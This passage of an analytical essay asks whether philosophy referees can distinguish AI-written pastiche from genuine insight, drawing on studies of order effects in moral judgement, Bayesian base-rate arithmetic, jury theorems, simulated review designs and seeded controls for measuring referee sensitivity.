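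By October 2026 Seth Lazar, now the executive editor of a new Oxford series on the philosophy of AI, took it for granted that AI systems can "one-shot a superficially-plausible philosophy paper" (quoted in Weinberg 2026, *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*). An author can now produce an essay like the one on plasma donors with a single request.

David Strohmaier, who works on both AI and philosophy at Cambridge, knows of no well-documented case in which AI has solved a philosophical problem. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) says that AI models tend to dwell on minor technical points, and he describes an AI-written computer science paper that exaggerated trivial details and left important ones to its appendices. He is still optimistic, because questions in one area of philosophy often depend on answers in others, and AI systems can follow up those connections on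 a scale that people can't. AI has already disproved a long-standing conjecture in geometry, and he thinks existing systems are inventive enough to formalise philosophical theories and search for counterexamples to them.

Experts who judge AI-written philosophy blind sometimes find it original. Yibo Meng and colleagues followed a group of scholars for three years. In interviews, the scholars denied that AI could think philosophically, but Weinberg reports that in blinded ratings they credited it with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers. Perhaps the answers were original and the scholars' comments in interviews reflected prejudice. Or perhaps the scholars mistook familiar ideas in an unfamiliar arrangement for new ideas, as referees of AI research proposals seem to have done before anyone carried the proposals out. Someone would have to search the literature for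 the ideas the scholars rated as original to find out which explanation is right.

Human philosophers write pastiche as well, so the sceptical argument applies to them too. That doesn't refute the argument, because philosophers already treat publication as weak evidence that a conclusion is true. Lewis Ross of the London School of Economics observes in *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) that they are notoriously reluctant to defer to one another's published findings. Although writers can produce polish without insight, polish is still some evidence of insight if essays with insights are polished more often than essays without them. It is weaker evidence when a language model may have written the essay.

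### Whether anything corrects the verdict later

Moral philosophy has partial tests of a referee's verdict, such as counterexamples, but no experiment that could overturn it. Suppose an essay defends the principle that people may withdraw the use of their bodies whatever the consequences. A critic might describe a boat passenger who refuses to go on holding the rope that keeps a child from drowning. If nearly everyone agrees that the passenger must hold on for another minute, that is a strong reason to doubt the principle, and a referee who accepted it made a mistake that others can point out.

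Strohmaier wants AI systems to run such tests in large numbers. He expects them to work best in more formal areas, such as decision theory, where a program can verify that a counterexample conflicts with a theory. In ethics, a program could find the conflict between the principle and the judgement about the rope, but a person would still have to decide which to give up.

Another partial test is whether an argument survives criticism. Thomson's has faced 55 years of it. Her critics have found many differences between the violinist and a fetus, but they have had to argue from those differences, which shows how much she changed the debate. However, this test is slow and works only on arguments that people criticise, so an essay doesn't pass it just by being published. And if referees reject a good argument and its author gives up, critics never get to test it.

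Arguments that survive criticism rarely win everyone's agreement. Ross notes that most philosophical publications seem to increase disagreement, and he suggests looking for progress in the small research communities that make up philosophy instead of in the profession as a whole. On that view, the most informative later test of the essay on promises would be whether the few dozen people who work on promising came to rely on its argument or kept having to answer it.

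### Wei Dai and Joe Carlsmith on judging AI philosophy

The lack of a quick test also makes it hard to train AI systems to do philosophy well. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and cryptocurrency, has written about this problem for years. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compares doing philosophy with drawing hands, which image generators used to give too many fingers. Anyone can see that a hand with six fingers is wrong, so developers get immediate feedback, and they can photograph more hands if they need better training data. In philosophy, they have no quick way to produce more good examples, no agreed account of what makes philosophical reasoning good, and no easy way to tell whether a system is improving.

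When Dai wrote the essay, in early 2024 or before, almost nobody trusted AI to do philosophy because it was so obviously bad at it. His biggest worry was that AI would seem to improve more than it really had, that many people would then start trusting it, and that it could be hard to persuade them to stop. In the terms used here, AI would have progressed from bad philosophy to competent pastiche, and people would mistake the pastiche for insight. He thinks the safest remedy is metaphilosophy, meaning an explicit understanding of what people are doing when they reason well about philosophical questions. That understanding would give referees a firmer basis for judging an essay than their own impression of it.

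Dai's comparison is persuasive about training, but it makes philosophical quality sound harder to detect than it is. A competent referee can point to a word that changes its meaning between premise and conclusion, just as a viewer can point to a sixth finger in a generated image. His worry applies best to essays with no such visible defect.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares much of the concern. In *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), which discusses using AI for research on how to keep AI safe, he says he thinks the conceptual part of that work is especially hard to evaluate because neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle it. But he also distinguishes evaluating the work itself from evaluating the process that produced it. People who can't tell whether an argument is good may still be able to learn whether the system that wrote it was trying to mislead them, or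 how well it does on questions whose answers they can check.

Blinded refereeing rules out this second kind of evidence, which may be the more useful kind when the text looks flawless. This evidence is also imperfect, because a system can be honest and excellent at mathematics and still be a poor judge of what people owe to the dying.

### How steady experts' moral judgements are

Many moral arguments rest on a judgement about a case, as Thomson's defence of abortion rests on the judgement that you may unplug yourself from the violinist. If experts' judgements about cases depend on irrelevant details, a referee may find an argument convincing because of how the author presented it.

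Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with the trolley problem, a pair of cases that most philosophers know well. In the Switch case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing a heavy man into its path. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order of such cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. People usually condemned Push in either order, but they tended to approve of Switch if they read it first and to judge it about as harshly as Push if they read it second.

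The order of the cases also seemed to influence which principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the experiment, participants said whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The view that it is worse, a version of the doctrine of double effect, would explain why Push is wrong when Switch is not. Schwitzgebel (2012) reports in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* that 62% of the philosophers who read Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first. When the researchers arranged a second pair of cases to influence answers in the same direction, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among philosophy PhDs with a specialisation or competence in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

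Schwitzgebel and Cushman later failed to reproduce the basic effect in these last results. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, they tested 497 philosophers, and the order of the cases made no significant difference to whether the philosophers accepted double effect (59% with Switch first and 62% with it second). But this later experiment had different accompanying questions, and too few philosophers took a version close to the original for a fair comparison, so it is uncertain whether the order of cases changes philosophers' principles.

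The order effect on judgements about the cases themselves did reappear. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. (Some participants read a version in which you drop the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him.) If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 30% of these specialists would have answered differently had they read the cases in the other order. That figure is rough because there were only 99 specialists, and the true one could be from about 12% to 48%.

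Wording had an even larger effect. The philosophers chose between two responses to a disaster expected to kill, for example, 800 people. One response would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 but would otherwise save nobody. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the researchers described the outcomes as people saved, and 79% preferred it when they described the same outcomes as deaths. Among academics in other fields, the figures were 43% and 83%.

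Neither expertise nor reflection seemed to make people's judgments less sensitive to the order in which they saw the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they already had stable opinions on the trolley problem were no less affected than the rest.

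Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* is slightly more favorable to philosophers. They tested how five kinds of misleading presentation affected moral philosophers and laypeople. By their stricter standard, only the disaster wording affected the philosophers, while laypeople also gave different answers depending on whether a question mentioned the people saved or the person killed. Overall, though, the philosophers were not significantly less affected than laypeople, and Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can predict without testing which biases experts will avoid.

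It's unclear how much of this carries over to refereeing. Participants without the extra instructions spent less than a minute on each case, whereas a referee may spend weeks on an essay and can reread it in any order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves doubt that someone like Thomson, who wrote a classic article on the trolley problem, would change her verdict because of the order. But an essay's author chooses the wording and the order of the cases rather than leaving the order to chance, and a system that writes 50 drafts can keep the one with the most persuasive order.

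The philosopher Mike Otsuka, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suspects that the order of cases has influenced the literature too. He wonders whether moral philosophers would have different intuitions about one variant of the trolley problem if they had first met it alongside a case like Push. Schwitzgebel replied that he and Cushman had taken a preliminary look at published papers on the problem and found no strong link between the order of the cases and the author's conclusions. If Otsuka is right, referees who agree with the literature may share intuitions that depend on the order in which philosophers first met the cases.

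### Which experts, and which moral views?

Referees also start from very different moral views. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 professional philosophers completed, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% towards deontology, which emphasises duties and rights, and 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results (respondents could choose more than one). Asked about pushing a man off a bridge to save five people, 56% said not to push, 22% said to push, and 22% gave another answer. If an editor chose two of these philosophers at random, there would be about a one-in-four chance (2 × 0.56 × 0.22 = 0.25) that one had said to push and the other had said not to.

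A fair referee can recognise a good argument for a view they reject, but philosophers also disagree about what counts as a reason. A strict consequentialist may think that you should stay connected to Thomson's violinist, because nine months in bed is a smaller loss than a death. This referee would consider Thomson's central judgement mistaken and would get less from the essay than a believer in rights would. An argument can therefore be insightful to some "informed readers" but not to others.

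Shi and Haupt (2026), in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, suggest that if an editor tried to get round this by having a language model imitate a wide range of philosophers, the range would be too narrow. They gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 philosophers and asked the models to answer the survey's questions as those philosophers would. The real philosophers' answers to a question varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' answers. The models also tied opinions too closely to specialisms. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason. In the models' answers, the gap averaged 69 points.

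Part of this uniformity may come from the method. Shi and Haupt set the models to give their most likely answer every time. If 60% of philosophers with a certain profile hold a view, even a model with a perfect estimate of that share would assign the view to all of them. The study also tested how models imitate other people rather than which views they would defend in an essay, and its newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the finding fits a more general concern. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind* that language models often struggle to produce diverse creative writing.

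This clustering matters because insights often separate views that people expect to go together. In 1970 it would have been natural to assume that anyone who considered a fetus a person opposed abortion. Thomson's essay granted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person, but still argued that abortion can be permissible. A model that relied on the usual pattern would be unlikely to write such an essay, and as a referee, it might take the combination for a mistake.

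### Why surprising conclusions are the hardest

If a referee already believes an essay's conclusion, misjudging the argument does little harm, since the conclusion has other support. The mistake matters more when the conclusion is surprising, because then only the argument supports it, and the referee's disbelief counts against that argument.

Suppose the essay on promises has four premises, and the referee thinks each is 90% likely to be true, independently of the others. The probability that all four are true is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. If the argument is valid, its conclusion must be at least that likely. But the conclusion is that a promise to a dying friend binds less tightly than a promise to a stranger, and before reading the essay, the referee thought this was only 10% likely. These estimates can't all be right. The referee must either come to believe the conclusion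 or decide that the premises are much less likely than they seemed, and logic does not determine which.

A referee who finds an argument's conclusion unbelievable can often reasonably reject its premises. People have good grounds for believing that promises to the dying matter a great deal, and a clever argument against that belief probably contains a mistake, even if nobody can find it right away. But the referee's disbelief could also come from mere unfamiliarity. In 1970 a referee might have thought it eccentric to argue that eating meat is wrong. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 45% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards that view. This shows that a position can seem much odder to one generation of experts than to another, though it doesn't prove the 45% right.

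A referee can try to turn the doubt into an objection. "The dead cannot defend their interests, so we owe them more care, not less" is a reason that the author can answer and other readers can assess, while "Nobody thinks that" only expresses surprise. Yet a doubt may be sound even when the referee can't put it into words, because experts often sense that an argument has gone wrong before they can say where. Rereading the argument doesn't settle the matter either, because it wears down resistance to bad arguments as well as unfamiliar ones.

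The sceptical argument is too pessimistic about essays with familiar conclusions, because a well-read referee can check the logic and recognise an old reason. It seems roughly right about essays with surprising conclusions, so referees are least able to judge the essays for which people would most want their help.

### Seeing the reason for oneself

An expert's verdict could be much better evidence than the sceptical argument allows if it rests on grasping a reason rather than on how well the essay reads, since pastiche can read well too. A referee who follows Thomson's argument and comes to see that a right to life need not include the use of someone's body has grasped the reason itself, and can defend it without mentioning the essay. It then makes no difference whether Thomson, Claude or a random assembly of words prompted the thought.

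Mistakenly thinking you have seen a good reason can feel the same as seeing one. Participants in the order experiments presumably felt that they were responding to the cases and not to the order in which they saw them. A referee's ability to explain and apply an argument afterwards is better evidence than the feeling. Someone who has understood Thomson's violinist argument should be able to restate it without the violinist, say what would defeat it, and apply it to a case she never mentions. A charitable referee may still supply part of the reason, but readers will then have a good reason to consider, even if the essay deserves less credit for it.

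This matters more if philosophy aims at understanding and not only at true conclusions, as the editors of *BJPS* believe. In the 2020 survey, 56% of philosophers said understanding was philosophy's most important aim and 42% said truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Lazar likewise says that progress, for his new series, means more than accumulating true claims, and he gives the series' annual conference a large role in achieving that progress.

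If readers mainly want understanding, an acceptance can't give it to them. A philosopher who learns only that referees approved the essay on promises has not learned why a promise to a dying friend might be less binding. The acceptance is a recommendation to read the essay, and readers who follow it can check the reasoning themselves. If the recommendation is mistaken, the reader wastes an afternoon and perhaps wrongly believes they have understood something.

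By contrast, someone who needs to act on the conclusion may have to rely on the referees. A hospital ethics committee deciding whether to honour a dead patient's instructions, for example, may have no time to work through the literature on promising. Ross offers some hope. He argues that locating progress in small research communities allows people to reject extreme pessimism about trusting philosophers' testimony. But a view that a community has settled on after years of argument deserves more trust than the first impressions of the two members who refereed the essay.

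## What an acceptance is worth when arguments are cheap to produce

How far a reader should trust an accepted essay depends partly on how well referees distinguish insight from competent imitation, and partly on the base rate, the share of submissions that contain an insight. Language models can greatly lower the base rate, because they let people submit dozens of competent essays without having anything new to say.

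### How much one acceptance tells a reader

Bayes' rule combines the base rate with the referees' acceptance rates:

share of accepted essays with an insight = (base rate × acceptance rate for insights) ÷ [(base rate × acceptance rate for insights) + ((1 − base rate) × acceptance rate for pastiche)]

Suppose that 1% of submitted essays contain an insight, and that referees accept 60% of those and 15% of the rest. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured them for moral philosophy. Out of 10,000 essays, referees would accept 60 of the 100 that contain an insight and 1,485 of the 9,900 that don't. Only about 4% of the 1,545 accepted essays would contain an insight.

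These referees do fairly well. They reject 85% of the pastiche and are four times as likely to accept an essay that contains an insight. If 10% of submissions contained an insight, 31% of accepted essays would. If the journal then received ten times as many submissions, and all the extra ones were pastiche, that share would fall to 4% even if the referees were just as accurate. The journal would soon run out of space and have to raise its standards. But it would then reject more insights too, and the NeurIPS committees agreed least about their most selective choices.

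It helps to have two panels judge each essay independently and to require both to accept it. Together they will accept 36% of the insights and 2.25% of the pastiche, so about 14% of the accepted essays will contain an insight. But they will also reject 64 of the 100 insights. It would take four such panels to make an accepted essay more likely than not to contain an insight, and all four would accept only 13 of the 100 insights.

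The 14% also depends on the two panels making unrelated mistakes. In the worst case, the second panel would accept every pastiche that the first had accepted and reject only insights. The share would then drop to 2.4%, lower than with one panel.

### Trying again elsewhere

Journals do the opposite of requiring two acceptances. An author whose essay one journal rejects can send it to another, and needs only one acceptance. If the chance of acceptance is *a* each time, the chance of at least one acceptance in *J* attempts is:

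1 − (1 − *a*)^*J*

A pastiche with a 15% chance of acceptance at each attempt has a 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56% chance of getting published within five attempts. An essay with an insight has a 99% chance. If every author were this persistent, only 1.8% of the published essays would contain an insight even after all that refereeing, compared with 1% of all the essays written.

The 56% may be too high, because a pastiche with an obvious fault will probably be rejected everywhere. But authors can improve an essay between attempts, and an AI can do this quickly if it has the referees' reports. For this reason, one commenter on Daily Nous suggests rejecting suspected AI papers without comments.

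Human authors have always been able to resubmit, and the results have been less dire than this calculation implies. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) offers an explanation. Its mathematical models show that authors do much of the filtering themselves when they decide where to send their work. In the models, an author loses something by submitting a paper, including time if the journal rejects it, and submits only if the reward for publication times the chance of acceptance exceeds that loss. At a 15% chance, the reward has to be about seven times the loss.

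Bergstrom and Gross also consider an extreme case in which authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try any number of journals. Only authors with the best papers submit, and they keep submitting until a journal accepts them. Referees are still necessary, but only because the prospect of rejection discourages everyone else. In a less extreme example, adding journals while keeping the total space fixed led to better published papers but gave referees more work.

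This self-selection depends on authors having something to lose. Someone who can generate an essay in minutes, and has dozens more ready, loses little if one spends six months under review. Self-selection also depends on authors having some idea of how good their work is, and people who haven't worked through an essay's argument themselves may have very little idea.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

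An author can also make many attempts before submitting anything. Suppose one language model writes 20 pastiche essays, each with a 15% chance of acceptance, and another scores them by how much referees are likely to approve of them. The author submits only the highest scorer. If the scores predicted referees' verdicts perfectly, the author would fail only when referees would have rejected all 20, so the chance of acceptance would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%. If the scores correlated at only 0.5 with the referees' own scores, and both followed a bell curve, the chance would still be about 45%, three times what it was without selection.

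Whether this misleads readers depends on what the score measures. A score that measured insight would help the author find the rare draft worth reading. But if the score measures only polish, the chosen draft is no more likely than the others to contain an insight, yet referees are more likely to accept it whether or not it contains one. On the same assumptions, they would accept about 90% of essays with an insight and 45% of pastiches. They would then be twice as likely to accept an essay with an insight as a pastiche, down from four times, and the share of accepted essays with an insight would fall from 4% to 2%.

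People chose Sakana's one successful paper from 24 complete write-ups. No published study seems to have measured how much this kind of selection helps AI-written philosophy. Models can be useful for such selection even if they are poor referees. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on language processing. Four of the models accepted nearly everything and the other two, including GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, while the conference had accepted less than a quarter. Models this lenient would be no use for deciding what to publish, but an author choosing among drafts only needs to know which one scores highest.

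### How many submissions there are

Submissions in machine learning have risen sharply. Verma reports that the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) reports that NeurIPS received 30,709 in 2026, up from 9,122 in 2021. These totals don't show how much of the rise is due to AI-written papers, because the field has also grown.

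Journals in other fields are seeing something similar. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News?*, reports that journals using ScholarOne, the submission system he manages, received 33% more manuscripts in early 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 17% growth the year before. Editors in applied linguistics and writing studies say their submissions have doubled or tripled in a year, according to the Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026).

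The clearest evidence that AI is driving the rise in submissions comes from management research. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that submissions to *Organization Science* have risen 42% since the release of ChatGPT, while the quality of the writing has fallen. *Time for Slow Philosophy*, an essay on what this means for philosophers, adds that AI-generated papers account for more than the whole increase, so submissions of other papers must have fallen. The journal invited authors to revise and resubmit only 3.2% of the papers that a detector classed as mostly AI-written, about a third of the usual rate. But an author who uses AI to write more than three times as many papers may still receive more of these invitations overall.

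For philosophy, the only evidence is editors' accounts. Daily Nous quotes editors who had recently received at least ten submissions with strong evidence of machine-generated content. Schuklenk says that some authors send *Bioethics* several manuscripts a week on a wide range of topics. At present, many such papers seem easy to reject. Kenny Easwaran thinks that nothing truly AI-authored gets past the editor's first reading, and that if a paper makes a point and argues for it throughout, a person was almost certainly thinking about it. Another commenter on Daily Nous, Jade Schiff, doubts that this will stay true as AI improves. Easwaran himself once recognised an AI-written paper only after a referee had commented on it, and had to apologise.

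Extra submissions also make refereeing less accurate, because editors have to ask more of their best referees or turn to less suitable ones. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, less accurate verdicts then attract more submissions, because weaker papers have a better chance of being accepted. The two problems reinforce each other, though Bergstrom and Gross don't expect the system to collapse completely.

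An editor can protect referees by rejecting more papers without review. In the model of a single journal, this benefits authors, readers and referees. But journals share referees, so editors send out too many doubtful papers, because the editor's own journal benefits from the reports while every journal is left with more tired referees. Charging authors to submit would discourage weak papers, but it would favour authors at rich institutions, and good authors might go to a journal that charged less.

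Universities could also reduce the reward for publishing a lot. *Time for Slow Philosophy* revives a 2015 proposal by the philosopher Jennifer Whiting that tenure and promotion committees should consider only a candidate's best three to five articles, or one book. A sixth article would then help a candidate only if it was better than one of the other five. This would remove one motive for flooding journals, but it wouldn't affect people who submit AI-written essays without wanting an academic career.

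### How far more referees help

If one referee's verdict is unreliable, the obvious remedy is to ask several and average their scores. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910, gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of *k* referees = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the intraclass correlation for a single referee. With the journal average of 0.34 that Bornmann and colleagues found, three referees have a reliability of 3 × 0.34 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 0.61, which is how strongly the average scores of two separate groups of three would correlate. Reaching 0.8 takes eight referees, or 14 if the true figure for one referee is 0.23, as the larger studies suggest.

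The formula works because referees' personal opinions partly cancel out. Averaging eight scores cuts the variance from those opinions to one eighth and leaves the part that referees share unchanged.

But the shared part may reflect something other than insight. If all referees like polished prose, averaging won't remove that preference. The last column of this table shows the case where half of what referees share is a response to insight and half is a response to polish.

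| Referees | Reliability of their average score | Share of the variation in that average due to insight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 30% |
| 8 | 0.80 | 40% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 46% |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 50% |

Adding referees makes the average score reflect insight more closely, but insight never accounts for more than half of the differences between essays' scores. Even an unlimited panel, which would always give an essay the same score, would leave the other half due to polish. The problem is worst for AI-written essays that someone has selected for polish, because referees will tend to make the same mistake about them.

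### Opening review to every reader

Few philosophy journals could find eight referees for every paper. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that an open system could get more reviews per paper from the same work. Authors would post their papers in a public archive, as physicists and mathematicians already do, and anyone could review them there. Journals normally ignore reports that other journals commissioned on a paper, but in an archive all of a paper's reviews would accumulate. This would also make resubmission less of a problem, since readers could see the four bad reviews as well as the good one.

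Their case for more reviewers starts from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician. Suppose a paper is either good or not, and each reader has the same chance of judging it correctly, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the number of readers grows. If each reader has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of three readers is right 65% of the time, of five readers 68%, and of 101 readers 98%.

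Arvan and colleagues prove similar results for two more realistic cases. In one, reviewers give numerical scores and the archive averages them. In the other, reviewers weigh a paper's features differently, so one might care too much about novelty and another too little. As long as these biases don't lean in one direction overall, they cancel out as the number of reviewers grows.

All of this requires readers to share a rough standard of quality and to apply it better than chance. Arvan and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts journals must already accept both assumptions, because refereeing would otherwise be pointless. That is a good reply to someone defending journals in general. But readers can be better than chance on most papers and worse than chance on unfamiliar insights, and in those cases adding readers makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If only 40% of readers would recognise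 the insight in an essay, a majority of a three-person panel will accept it 35% of the time, and a majority of a 101-person panel only 2% of the time. An author with a good but unpopular argument should therefore prefer a small panel, where luck matters more.

Arvan and colleagues suspect that the referees journals choose are more conservative than outsiders, since established specialists have their own theories to protect. Outsiders may well be more open to a surprising argument about promises, but they are less likely to know whether someone has already made it. The proposed archive would partly address this by showing the average score from recognised experts next to the average from everyone. A large gap between the two would give readers a reason to assess the argument themselves.

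The theorems also require readers to make their mistakes independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this assumption is in fundamental tension with competence, the assumption that each reader is more likely to be right than wrong. For example, readers may judge 60% of essays correctly on average, but if a polished pastiche misleads them all in the same way, their errors aren't independent. One could consider that essay alone and treat the remaining differences between readers as independent, but each reader may then be more likely to be wrong than right.

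In an open archive, earlier reviews can also influence later reviewers. Arvan and colleagues reply that some influence is harmless if reviewers add a little judgement of their own. They cite studies in which researchers predicted whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where participants could see what others thought, did at least as well as private surveys. This is encouraging, but a replication eventually shows who was right, and moral philosophy has no such result to reward people for departing from a mistaken consensus.

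Open review may also fail because few people take part. Lorig, who supports it, cites a study in which only about 7% of the biology and medical papers posted on two archives in 2020 received even one comment over roughly seven months. He also expects famous authors to attract most of the attention. He would recruit a small rotating group to ensure that every paper got some reviews, and make reviews count towards academics' careers. But easily produced AI essays would give that group more papers to review, and easily produced AI reviews could distort the scores unless the archive verified who its reviewers were.

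Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) point out that the theorems' results for very large crowds have little practical relevance to panels of a realistic size. They simulated small panels in which chairs decide how much weight to give each reviewer. In many cases, adding reviewers improved decisions more than adding chairs did, but in some cases adding chairs helped more.

### A simulation of other designs

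Organisers could add reviews only to the papers where they matter most. Arbuzov and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in a simulated machine-learning conference. Each simulated paper has a quality, and each reader sees that quality plus random error. The researchers set the size of the error to match the disagreement in the two NeurIPS experiments.

In the simulation of the current system, three referees read every paper and the conference accepts about a quarter of submissions. It accepts 74% of the papers whose true rank is between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 5% of the papers in the bottom half. The bottom half contains so many papers that about one in ten accepted papers comes from it. Using eight referees per paper raises the 74% to 90%, but takes 16 hours of expert time per paper instead of six.

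Limiting submissions would do little good, and it would reduce the number of papers without making the verdicts more accurate. ICLR's new restriction on authors who have never published at a major venue would cut reviewing hours by about 4%, mostly by blocking newcomers whose papers were about as good as everyone else's. Letting each lead author submit only their two best papers would cut the hours by about a quarter, but would also keep out about 6% of the top papers.

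In the most successful design, an AI system first turns away the 20% of papers that seem least ready. One author of every submission has to serve as a reader and rank sets of ten short summaries, all written to the same template. After 20 readers have ranked each summary, the top 30% of submissions go to three readers for full review. This design accepts 95.5% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, and takes 3.4 hours per paper. Even if ranking a summary were three times as error-prone as a full review, it would still accept 86% of them. The main drawback is that most rejected authors would no longer get a written review.

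The simulation defines quality as whatever readers agree on, so it can't show whether they are right. Arbuzov and colleagues illustrate the danger by adding a shared bias toward good presentation. Under the current system, a second committee then accepts 56% of the first committee's choices instead of about 50%, so the verdicts look more reliable. But the system accepts only 66% of the papers ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, instead of 75% in the same set of runs without the bias. The bias hardly affects the staged design, but only because the simulation assumes that a standard summary removes the effects of presentation. The simulation also includes no low-effort papers, so it hasn't tested the staged design against large numbers of pastiches.

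Short summaries might suit philosophy in one respect, because an old argument is easier to recognise without its new vocabulary. "The donor may stop giving plasma because a right to life is not a right to another person's body" would remind most ethicists of Thomson. But whether an argument works often depends on details that a summary leaves out. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that ranking summaries might favour work that is easy to summarise and hard to dispute. In 1970, a one-paragraph summary of Thomson's essay could easily have put readers off, because it would have described the kidnapped violinist without the pages that explain why the case matters.

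## Changes to what referees are given and asked to do

Adding referees doesn't correct a preference they all share, such as a liking for polished prose. Organisers could instead change what referees read and which questions they answer, and measure how well they do. Most proposals of this kind come from computer science, and nobody seems to have tested them on moral philosophy.

### Measuring the referees

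A seeded control is a text of known origin and quality that organisers place among the submissions. Referees agree beforehand to read some controls but aren't told which texts they are. If some controls contain an insight and others are pastiche, organisers can calculate the hit rate (the share of insights that referees accept) and the false-acceptance rate (the share of pastiches they accept). The journal hoaxes could not reveal the hit rate, because the hoaxers submitted only papers they considered worthless.

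Neither rate means much alone, since referees who accept everything have a hit rate of 100%. Psychologists combine the two in a sensitivity score called d′ ("d-prime"), which they also use for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-acceptance rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. If referees accept 60% of the insights and 15% of the pastiches, d′ is 0.25 − (−1.04), or about 1.3. Referees who could not distinguish insights from pastiches would have a d′ of 0. A referee with a d′ of 1.3 who compared one insight with one pastiche would prefer the insight about 82% of the time.

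The score separates discernment from strictness. A panel that accepts 90% of insights and 50% of pastiches may look careless, but its d′ is also about 1.3. It can tell the two apart as well as the first panel and only needs to raise its standard. (This assumes that referees' scores for each kind of essay follow bell curves of equal width.)

Researchers already use planted errors to test AI referees. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 30 real preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The researchers planted four types of error at three levels of severity and used clean copies to count false alarms. Three leading language models given the same one-sentence prompt differed by about 50 percentage points in the share of errors they found.

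*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a similar exercise for people, in which machine-learning researchers had an hour to look for 36 planted errors in an AI-generated paper. They had to locate and explain each error they reported. Philosophy editors should copy that requirement, because it would help them tell a referee who found the flaw from one who merely disliked the paper.

Pastiche controls are fairly easy to make in moral philosophy. Organisers could move a famous argument to a new setting, as in the essay on plasma donors. They could also take a good essay and remove the step that makes its argument work. The original and the altered version would be on the same topic, equally polished and almost equally long, and no referee should see both.

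Insights to use as controls are much harder to find, because they have to be both good and new to the referees. Articles that journals have accepted but not yet published would be new, but their acceptance can't establish that they are good when the reliability of peer review is in doubt. It might be better to have a group of specialists spend weeks discussing one another's unpublished arguments and keep only those that nearly all of them think supply a new reason. Organisers could also add forgotten arguments from old journals, and discard the report of any referee who recognised the source.

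Controls chosen like this would probably make referees look better than they are, since an insight that nearly everyone recognises after discussion is easier to judge than a disputed one. The controls would also reflect any blind spot that the specialists share. With only 20 controls of each kind, a measured d′ of 1.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 2.2, which is precise enough to assess a whole pool of referees but not nearly precise enough to rank individuals.

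### Checklists

Liu and colleagues analysed NeurIPS reviews from 2021 and found that referees of the same paper mostly raise different issues. They propose giving all referees a checklist based on what earlier referees criticised. Their program splits old reviews into separate points and keeps only facts and requests that a reader can check against the paper. It then groups similar points into a tree, with thousands of narrow questions at the bottom and a few broad ones at the top, such as whether the paper compares its method with the right alternatives.

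The program chooses how detailed the checklist should be by finding the level at which the questions raised by two referees of the same paper overlap much more than those raised by referees of different papers. Questions that are too broad apply to every paper, and no two referees raise the same question if the questions are too narrow. Liu and colleagues compared eight levels, and the one with 100 questions did best for both NeurIPS and ICLR.

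Most tests of the checklists used language models to simulate referees with narrow interests. The average score from nearly 50 of these simulated referees counted as the correct score for each paper. With a checklist, the mean squared error of a three-referee panel fell by 58% on 30 NeurIPS papers and by 21% on 30 ICLR papers. But the checklist also biased scores slightly, and adding referees does not average that bias out. Panels of about ten simulated referees for NeurIPS, or five for ICLR, did just as well without the checklist.

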